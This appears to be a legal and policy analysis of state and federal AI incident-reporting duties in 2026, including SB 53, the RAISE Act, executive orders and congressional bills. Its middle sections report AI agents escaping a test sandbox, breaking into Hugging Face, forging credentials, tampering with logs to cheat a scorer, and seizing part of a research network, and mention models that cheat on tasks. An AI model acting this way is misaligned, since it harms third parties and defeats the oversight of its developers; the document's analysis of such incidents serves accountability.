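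These gaps matter more if the strongest models stay inside the companies. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills, for her November Axios article, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They said these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe they can be safely released. Some people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models.

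The article's sources are anonymous, and it gives no test results that an outsider could check. But keeping a model internal clearly does change what a developer must report. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to third parties. If it never does, the confidential summary becomes the main regular report on that model under state law. Mills describes one proposal under which companies would keep the most capable systems to themselves and give outsiders access through products in fields such as science and mathematics. Whether such a product counted as deployment would depend on whether its customers were using the model. A customer who sends the model instructions is using it, but one who buys a finished proof or drug design arguably is not.

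### Who can see the reports

All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws, so an official can refuse a journalist's request for them. The exemption does not stop a developer from publishing its own report, and the statutes do not expressly protect the reports from a court order in a lawsuit.

New York's exemption appears to cite the wrong section. It covers internal-use reports made under section 1421 of the General Business Law, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. The error probably arose when drafters adapted California's text, which puts the duty in the earlier section. Someone seeking a summary could argue that the exemption does not apply, though a court would probably apply it as the legislature evidently intended.

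Inside Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may see reports on internal use. The rules for passing information to other parts of government differ more between the states:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| May share incident reports with | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
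| Express power to share internal-use summaries | No | Yes | No |
| Trade secrets and security risks | Officials must "strongly consider" them | Officials may consider them | Officials must "strongly consider" them |
| First yearly report | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

A large developer's summary may stay at Cal OES, while New York can pass a similar summary to a federal agency. New York's office must also consider sending reports and summaries to the state's Attorney General, who enforces the act. It is sensible for a company's lawyers to assume that anything filed in New York may reach an enforcement agency.

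Federal reporting could replace some of the state filings. Each act lets officials designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident reporting requirements, which developers could then follow instead. Under SB 53, the federal rule doesn't have to require any report to California. In New York, a developer using this option must send the state office a copy of each federal incident report. When Davis Polk wrote about the final New York act of March 2026, it found no federal standard that would qualify.

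The yearly reports give lawmakers anonymized, combined information about critical safety incidents, and must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because so few companies train frontier models. If a year had only one incident, almost any useful detail could identify the developer. California's report doesn't have to cover internal-use summaries. New York and Illinois also call for other information that officials consider relevant to frontier model safety, which could include general lessons from the summaries.

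Cal OES's portal page does not give the number of reports received, and there appears to be no official count elsewhere. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether developers have had no qualifying incidents, have decided that doubtful cases did not qualify, or have filed reports that remain confidential. California's first annual report could at least show how many incidents the agency has reviewed.

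## Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026?

OpenAI probably had no duty to report the intrusion under state AI law, but the case for a duty is stronger than California officials suggested in August. Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force at the time. Nobody was hurt, so the answer depends on its provision about models that deceive their developer, and the best evidence on that point came out after the officials gave their view.

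### What happened and who disclosed it

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment without internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

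| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, closes some gaps and later resumes testing |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its own agents to the breach |
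| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| July 28 | OpenAI reports that the models also got into accounts on four other services |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |

Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it when it disclosed the intrusion, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in his reconstruction. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, gained full control of at least one server, and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

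OpenAI said in its July 28 update that the models had used one of the four accounts on other services to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read the contents of the other two. The company had also found a few accounts that models had accessed during other evaluations, and it promised to keep notifying the services' owners.

The outside investigation was narrow. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Mission Local reported that they also agreed not to examine how well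 OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about what the agents did but much less about when the company should have noticed, which is when a reporting deadline would start.

### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the intrusion caused no deaths, injuries or losses on a catastrophic scale. Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) therefore concentrates on the fourth, a model's use of deception against its developer. Some accounts of the law omit this provision. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, describes a reporting duty that covers only deaths, injuries and damage above $1 billion.

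The provision also covers frontier models that a company never releases. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the research model could well qualify. A regulator would have to confirm how much computing power was used to train it.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when little was known about the models' methods. They thought the models might have used deceptive techniques, since the models tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information. But the models might have used every available means to solve the task, without hiding anything.

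The August investigation provides much stronger evidence of deception. According to a summary by Greenblatt, agents spent days trying to trick the test's scoring system into accepting cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. OpenAI says many agents already had the correct answer but believed the scoring system would also check how they had found it. It did not, so the effort gained them nothing. The statute does not clearly require the deception to succeed.

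It does require the model to use deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI could argue that a scoring system is neither a control nor monitoring, and that the agents were trying to raise their scores, not escape oversight. But OpenAI runs these evaluations partly to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so a faked score could weaken a real control. A simpler example is that, according to OpenAI's own timeline, agents forged administrator credentials for one of its internal systems on July 13. A forged credential defeats an access control by giving a false identity. The remaining doubt is whether fooling a computer system counts as deception "against the frontier developer".

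### Did the exception for evaluations apply?

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published in July, says the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". Arnold and Llerena disagree, because the statute excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skills on set tasks in a controlled environment. As far as they knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company.

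Their reading fits the text better. KQED's would exempt anything a model did during a safety test, which would make that phrase pointless. A lawyer for OpenAI could still argue that hacking often involves using false credentials and covering one's tracks, so a hacking test invites deception. That argument works for deceiving the test's intended targets, but less well for deceiving OpenAI's own systems, which were not supposed to be targets.

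KQED's reading of the exception also would not cover any deception during training, because training is not an evaluation. According to OpenAI's August account, agents first set up the message board and reached the internet during training runs in May and June.

### Did the deception show an increased risk of catastrophe?

The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. Better hacking skills make a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models. An intrusion with limited financial loss and no injuries is also far from causing 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

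OpenAI's public statements support the opposite case. In July it said the incident implied that hacking abilities seen in tests also apply in real-world settings. In August it called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. These statements would make it awkward for OpenAI to tell a regulator that the incident revealed no material increase in risk.

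But the wording ties the increase in risk to the manner of the deception. The alarming parts of the episode were the hacking and the cooperation among roughly 1,200 agents. Tampering with a test score is weaker evidence of catastrophic risk. The forged credentials are harder to separate from the hacking, so they are probably the best argument for a duty to report. That argument would still have to connect them to harm on the statutory scale, and it would most likely fail there. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien also concluded, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, that the event probably fell below the reporting thresholds of all three state laws.

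If the intrusion did qualify, OpenAI's public announcement would not have satisfied the law, which requires a report to Cal OES. The report would have been due on August 3, 15 days after the July 19 alert. Someone could argue for an earlier deadline because an OpenAI team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or understand its significance. SB 53 doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If one team's observation is enough, OpenAI might have had to report in June, before the agents reached Hugging Face. But the May conduct would have had to meet every element of the deception provision, and passing notes without permission is not obviously deceptive.

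### What did state officials conclude?

Two committees of the California State Assembly held a hearing on August 10, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether Cal OES had received any reports through its portal. Jonathan Snow, the agency's deputy director for homeland security, answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. He did not give a number. He had testified earlier that the recent incidents came to light through voluntary disclosure.

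Snow didn't say which element was missing. Bauer-Kahan then listed the requirements as she understood them, including injury or death to 50 people or a billion dollars in damage, and Snow didn't mention deception in reply. So it is unclear whether Cal OES had considered the deception provision, the only one that might have applied. Snow spoke 16 days before the investigators published their evidence of log tampering. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, would not classify the incident while the company was still investigating.

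Bauer-Kahan remarked that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would produce. She was right about this incident, because a mandatory report could have been only a few lines long and would have been confidential, whereas OpenAI published 37 pages and the investigators published 91. But voluntary disclosure covers only the incidents a company chooses to disclose. Mission Local noted that in early September Reuters connected OpenAI to a May incident, previously unknown to the public, in which agents hijacked a German website.

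### Should companies have to report before anyone is hurt?

Arnold and Llerena criticize the deception provision because a company doesn't have to report until it has established that a model deceived it and that the risk of catastrophe rose. They argue that the purpose of a report is to help people find such things out. They would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even if no harm followed. They would base the duty to report on how much the government or the public could learn from an event, so it would cover unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures.

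On August 21, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask for changes to SB 53, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Its proposal is narrower. Developers would have to monitor models for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. This clearly covers the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" might also cover a failed attempt. It does not cover the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own research network over the following week. It also would not cover a model that lied to its developer without accessing anyone else's computers, or a test result showing that a model could help make a biological weapon.

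The main objection to a broad rule is that officials would receive too many trivial reports. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to capture every cybersecurity incident at AI companies. The concern is serious because METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena mention, so a duty to report every unexpected shortcut would produce a very large number of reports. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring very little information about a wide range of events and demanding reports only for the worst ones. That would reduce the work for companies, but agency staff would still have to pick out the important reports. OpenAI's test would be easier to apply because it describes specific conduct. A legislature could combine the two approaches by adding theft of a model's weights and serious breaches of the developer's own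 controls to OpenAI's list.

### Unreleased models and periodic reports

Constantin describes OpenAI's request as extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The incident provision arguably covers many of these models already, though a model early in training might not yet have passed the computing threshold. The duty to monitor would be the more important change, since OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after it ended.

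Kyla Guru, an Anthropic witness at the August hearing, asked whether the computing threshold should be lower, because less capable models were also doing dangerous things. One of the models in Anthropic's recent incidents was not a frontier model.

Arnold and Llerena also favor regular reports on unreleased models. If a company has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, it has a reason to do fewer or worse ones. SB 53's internal-use summaries have this weakness. Requiring reports on a fixed schedule, with minimum contents, would largely fix it, and the law could let companies combine and anonymize events so that they are not punished for assessing risks thoroughly.

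A periodic report also arrives too late to help a victim. Arnold and Llerena would reserve fast reporting for the most severe incidents and allow more time for events like the Hugging Face breach. That makes sense if the aim is for officials to learn from an incident, but less sense for Hugging Face, which spent several days investigating an attacker it could not identify. Arnold and Llerena also suggest a simple notice first and a fuller account later where immediate reporting would interfere with stopping an incident. Such a notice would have been useful in July if the law had also allowed officials to pass it to Hugging Face.

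### Cost and confidentiality

Opponents of SB 53 complained in 2025 that it would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and lead to a messy patchwork of state laws, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Filling in the form SB 53 requires costs almost nothing, but investigating what happened can be expensive. The outside investigators alone used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Lindsay said OpenAI's advisers were going through billions of agent actions.

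A company would have to do much of this work after a serious breach anyway, so counting all of the expense as a cost of reporting is misleading. For lesser events, the expense is a good reason not to require a full investigation every time. Arnold and Llerena would give agencies the power to obtain more detail when they need it, which seems a better use of money than requiring long reports on everything.

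The Hugging Face case also weakens the claim that detailed reports must expose secrets. Wijk and colleagues published a long account of how the agents behaved, and stated that, apart from redactions they had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had agreed to this and had a say in the terms. A company forced to share its records with a state agency would have less control over them.

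Arnold and Llerena accept that companies need clear promises of confidentiality, but they worry more that information will reach a state agency and go no further. That could happen to California's internal-use summaries, even though federal officials are better placed to judge a threat to national security. Arnold and Llerena would also let governments warn vulnerable companies and publish what they safely can, because outside experts did much of the useful early analysis of the July attack. Sharing more information increases the chance of a leak, especially of details about unfixed security flaws. A rule letting officials share a warning before the full technical report would limit that risk.

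### Has California changed the law?

Arnold and Llerena would let an agency adjust the reporting rules by regulation, since some events will become routine and new ones will appear. California's legislature moved away from this approach in 2025. To meet opponents' concerns, it replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers with annual recommendations to lawmakers, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Changing the definition of a critical safety incident also requires a new statute. This gives companies some certainty, but the state has to wait for the legislature to act each time models do something lawmakers did not foresee.

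Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered his law, SB 53, strong. He said he and the governor had worked to produce a bill that was "meaningful and impactful" and that the governor would sign, but that the work was not finished because AI keeps changing. In September he told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He can defend SB 53 as the most he could get signed and still prefer SB 1047. But his defense does not answer the criticism that the reporting rule missed the first major event of the kind its supporters had warned about. Governor Newsom's office replied to such criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

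California does not appear to have amended SB 53's incident rules as of early December 2026. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended on August 31, and the governor had until September 30 to act on passed bills. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports two new laws on independent verification of AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 gives the state until January 1, 2028 to certify organizations that can test frontier models. Certifying testers does not change what a developer must report after an incident. On November 10, Singer and colleagues wrote that California still needed to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

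## What must the federal government be told?

For about a year, developers of the most powerful AI models had a general duty to give the federal government their safety test results. President Joe Biden created this duty in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense and collect information from companies. The duty applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, general-purpose models above a computing threshold. Until Commerce chose a different threshold, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The state laws later adopted the 10^26 figure.

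A company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, and what it had done in response. At first, the required results were those from any tests the company had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy itself.

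Under the 2023 order, a developer that found its unreleased model could break into well-defended corporate networks would have had to tell the Commerce Department. No state law requires as much. But a company that ran no tests had no results to report under the order, and SB 53's internal-use summaries have the same weakness.

The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to collect this information every quarter, but never finished the rule. Critics argued that Congress had not written the Defense Production Act, a law about wartime production, to support open-ended monitoring of software companies. No court had ruled on that argument when President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes. Because an executive order created the duty, a later president could try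 to restore it without Congress, provided the act is still in force.

### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release if the developer agrees. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access since 2024, and many of the other leading developers did the same in early May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank.

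When Commerce announced the 2024 agreements, it described access to major new models before and after their release, and joint research on risks. It did not describe a duty for companies to share the results of their own tests. The government can therefore test the models itself, within the limits of its time and methods. If a developer has already seen its model deceive a monitor, CAISI might have to find this out through its own testing.

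Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, even when the company volunteers the information. An engineer who tells CAISI that a model passed every deception test, knowing that it failed one, could face prosecution. The engineer probably could not be prosecuted for never mentioning deception testing, unless some other rule required the disclosure.

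### The June 2026 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create two things. One was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework under which developers can:

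- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to selected partners, which may be well before the public release, so a government tester could see the model earlier than many summaries of the order suggest. But the order provides for access to the model and does not mention the developer's own test results. Its definition of a covered model depends entirely on hacking ability. A model would not qualify just because it could help make a nerve agent or had lied to its developer.

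The order also set up a clearinghouse, run with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. A developer whose model discovers a flaw in widely used software can report it there. Reporting is also voluntary and concerns the flaw more than the model that found it.

Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Just Security, a law and policy forum, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a system anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would support it. The NYU Stern center still sees the order as a stronger foundation for a mandatory system than the 2023 order was, because such a system would need the order's government benchmark for determining when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

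The White House says it finalized the framework on August 1 but has not published it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework that month under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal offices on September 1. The suit also seeks the names of the participating companies and the framework's legal basis. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework.

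*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, identifies questions this leaves open, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question could affect how many findings come to light. The UK AI Security Institute has tested several American models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, and a ban on sharing would remove one of the few outside testers with enough staff to test these models.

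### The export controls of June 12

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter directing it to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone, and restored them on July 1.

The letter relied on export control law, which lets Commerce tell a specific company that it needs a license for a specific kind of transaction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the law covers what Commerce did. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or source code. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access is not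 a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. The essay argues against this because engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It also points out that the letter applied to all foreign nationals, although the rule it cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23.

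The letter restricted access but did not ask Anthropic to disclose a finding. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, seems to have prompted the letter, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. If so, the government acted on another company's finding about a model already on sale, without any agreed threshold for what was too dangerous. If a developer doesn't disclose a weakness, a customer or business partner may report it first.

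### Has voluntary disclosure become a condition of release?

Conner's article calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, an argument he makes at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one, and that the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer.

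His best evidence is OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6, which came next. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it then limited the June 26 launch to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the models broadly. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

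The administration's political opponents are not the only ones to make this diagnosis. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, argued on the day of the GPT-5.6 launch that the voluntary program was really an involuntary system of preapproval. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

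These events show that the government can delay a release, but they are weaker evidence that a company must disclose information before it can release a model. Anthropic had been giving Commerce access to its models since 2024 and had announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April, and it still lost both models for almost three weeks. OpenAI briefed officials before its launch, and the immediate result was a restriction. So disclosure does not guarantee a release. Evidence that it is necessary would be a case where a company refused to share a covered model and suffered for it, but neither Conner's account nor the others describe one.

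Even so, a developer with a very capable hacking model would be reckless to launch it without talking to the government first. Just Security expects courts to block a permit system that has no statute behind it, but a ruling months later is little help to a company whose product is offline now. Conner also describes a separate fight in which the Defense Department has tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Companies have reason to take officials' requests seriously even when the legal theory behind them is unsound. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects that outsiders cannot check.

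The arrangement has large gaps as a disclosure rule. No published text specifies which findings a developer must share or when. A company could give the NSA access to a model but withhold its own worst test results without breaking any publicly known rule. The government's leverage comes from the company's wish to sell the model, so it is weakest when a developer keeps a model for its own staff. Because the framework is unpublished, a company cannot tell whether officials ask the same of its competitors.

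### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls are supposed to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and to keep models from hacking into other systems.

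Neither account mentions a promise to report incidents or test results to the government or the public. Under the accord, a company reports problems to its own directors. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and the reported terms would not require it to tell any agency what it had found.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no way to enforce it. He said a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement. An overseer could ask for incident reports but would need some other law to compel them. In October, the White House called for immediate disclosure of incidents, which went further than the accord but was not binding either.

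Critics objected to relying on the companies' own judgment. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Duball mentions a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before its models attacked Hugging Face. Internal controls do little if managers overrule the employees who raise concerns. An outside auditor and a board committee would at least give those employees two more places to report them, and might leave a written record.

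The accord may have legal effects its signatories did not intend. If a company falsely announces that it has an auditor, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the announcement as deceptive. If the claim concerns catastrophic risk, it could also violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have a separate plan for a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that their talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called publicly in September for companies to coordinate on testing and audits. FINRA is a private body that requires its members to report certain violations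 and customer complaints, usually within 30 days. It can do so because federal law requires most brokers to join and the SEC supervises it. An AI body without similar backing could write the same rule, but developers that disliked it could leave.

### Cyber incidents and CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is the closest thing to a general federal reporting law for hacks. It will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

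These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it and moved its target to May 2026. Merken and Scarcella did not include CIRCIA among the reporting rules in their September 2026 explainer. This suggests that the duties were not yet in force, though the explainer was about AI, not infrastructure. It also mentioned existing federal rules that require some healthcare and financial companies to report breaches of personal information.

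Under the proposed rule, a large AI developer would probably count as part of the information technology sector. But the duty to report falls on the organization whose systems suffered the incident. Hugging Face, if large enough to be covered, might have had to report the July intrusion. OpenAI would not have had to report that intrusion merely because its models carried it out. It might have had to report its agents' takeover of part of its own research network, if the damage was substantial and CISA accepted that a company's own software can act "without lawful authority" on that company's systems.

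CIRCIA would not cover a capability finding. It excludes events that threaten a computer system without compromising it, so a successful attack on a mock network is not a cyber incident. CIRCIA would therefore be a poor substitute for the state AI reports.

### Bills in Congress

Several proposals in Congress, most of them prompted by the events of July, would go further. On July 30, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups also asked the administration for an independent investigation of the OpenAI breach, including whether existing reporting mechanisms were adequate. MeriTalk reported that the coalition wanted the findings to lead to a rules-based process for assessing risk.

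The descriptions below draw on Merken and Scarcella and on Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The last column shows how each proposal would apply to the developer whose unreleased model can break into corporate networks.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Would the government learn of the test result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting bill | One sponsor, whom Merken and Scarcella do not name | Require reports of dangerous behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight | Perhaps not, if the model only followed instructions |
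| Audit bill | Six House members from both parties | Require independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors that Commerce accredits | Only if auditors found it and had to pass it on |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend | No, since the model did nothing unintended |
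| NSA testing | Senator Mark Warner (Democrat) | Require developers to submit the most powerful models to the NSA before public release | Probably, through the NSA's own tests, but only before a release |
| Duty of care | Senators, whom Merken and Scarcella do not name | Require companies to show that they took reasonable steps to prevent harm, with Commerce able to seek evidence | If Commerce asked |

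The reporting bill comes closest to filling the gap in the state laws, since its sponsor described it as a way to "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm". If its wording doesn't limit reporting to catastrophic risks, it would cover many alignment findings that companies can now keep private. It could also lead to the large number of trivial reports that California officials want to avoid.

The shutdown bill might not give Homeland Security the information it needs to act. The department can't stop a model that has escaped its developer's control unless somebody reports the escape, so the shutdown power would work better alongside a duty to report. Warner's proposal doesn't rely on the developer's candor, because the government would run the tests, but it would miss a model that the company never released.

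None of these proposals has become law. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse, with Trump still opposed to federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Congress has also tried to preempt state AI rules, so far without success. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

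## Can the state duties be overridden or struck down?

Congress could replace the three state laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315) with a federal statute, and a court could block parts of them. Neither had happened by early December 2026. Nobody appears to have sued over any of the three, though a very recent case might have gone unnoticed. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, developers must comply with the laws that have taken effect.

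### Why an executive order is not enough

Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, so it can override a state law only if a statute gives the president that power. A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law, but only within the authority Congress gave the agency.

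President Trump's order of December 11, 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), partly acknowledges this limit. It says the administration must "act with the Congress" to create a national standard. Until one exists, it directs federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The Justice Department must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
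- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- Commerce must deny some broadband funds to states with onerous AI laws. Other agencies must consider giving certain grants only to states that agree not to enforce such laws while they receive the money.

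The FCC standard would be the most direct threat to the duties to publish and report. The commission does not appear to have adopted one, and its authority to do so is doubtful. Congress created it to regulate communications by wire and radio, and no statute clearly gives it power over the safety of AI models. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the commission could not bar all state net-neutrality rules after giving up its own authority to regulate net neutrality. An AI standard could fail to override state law for a similar reason.

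The task force can't invalidate a law either without persuading a judge. In August 2026 the Justice Department filed in support of a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The ban restricts what software may do rather than requiring disclosure, so the case is a poor guide to how SB 53 would fare.

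The order also tells the task force to argue that existing federal regulations preempt state laws. The states have a good counterargument for frontier AI, since there is no binding federal rule for their laws to conflict with, and the June 2026 framework for testing models before release is voluntary. If a federal law prohibited a company from publishing a test result, the state acts would allow the company to redact it.

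States have continued to legislate since the order. New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois followed in July. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress can clearly preempt these laws, and two drafts in 2026 would have done so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first on June 4. It would have barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have had to address catastrophic risks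 and disclose them. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

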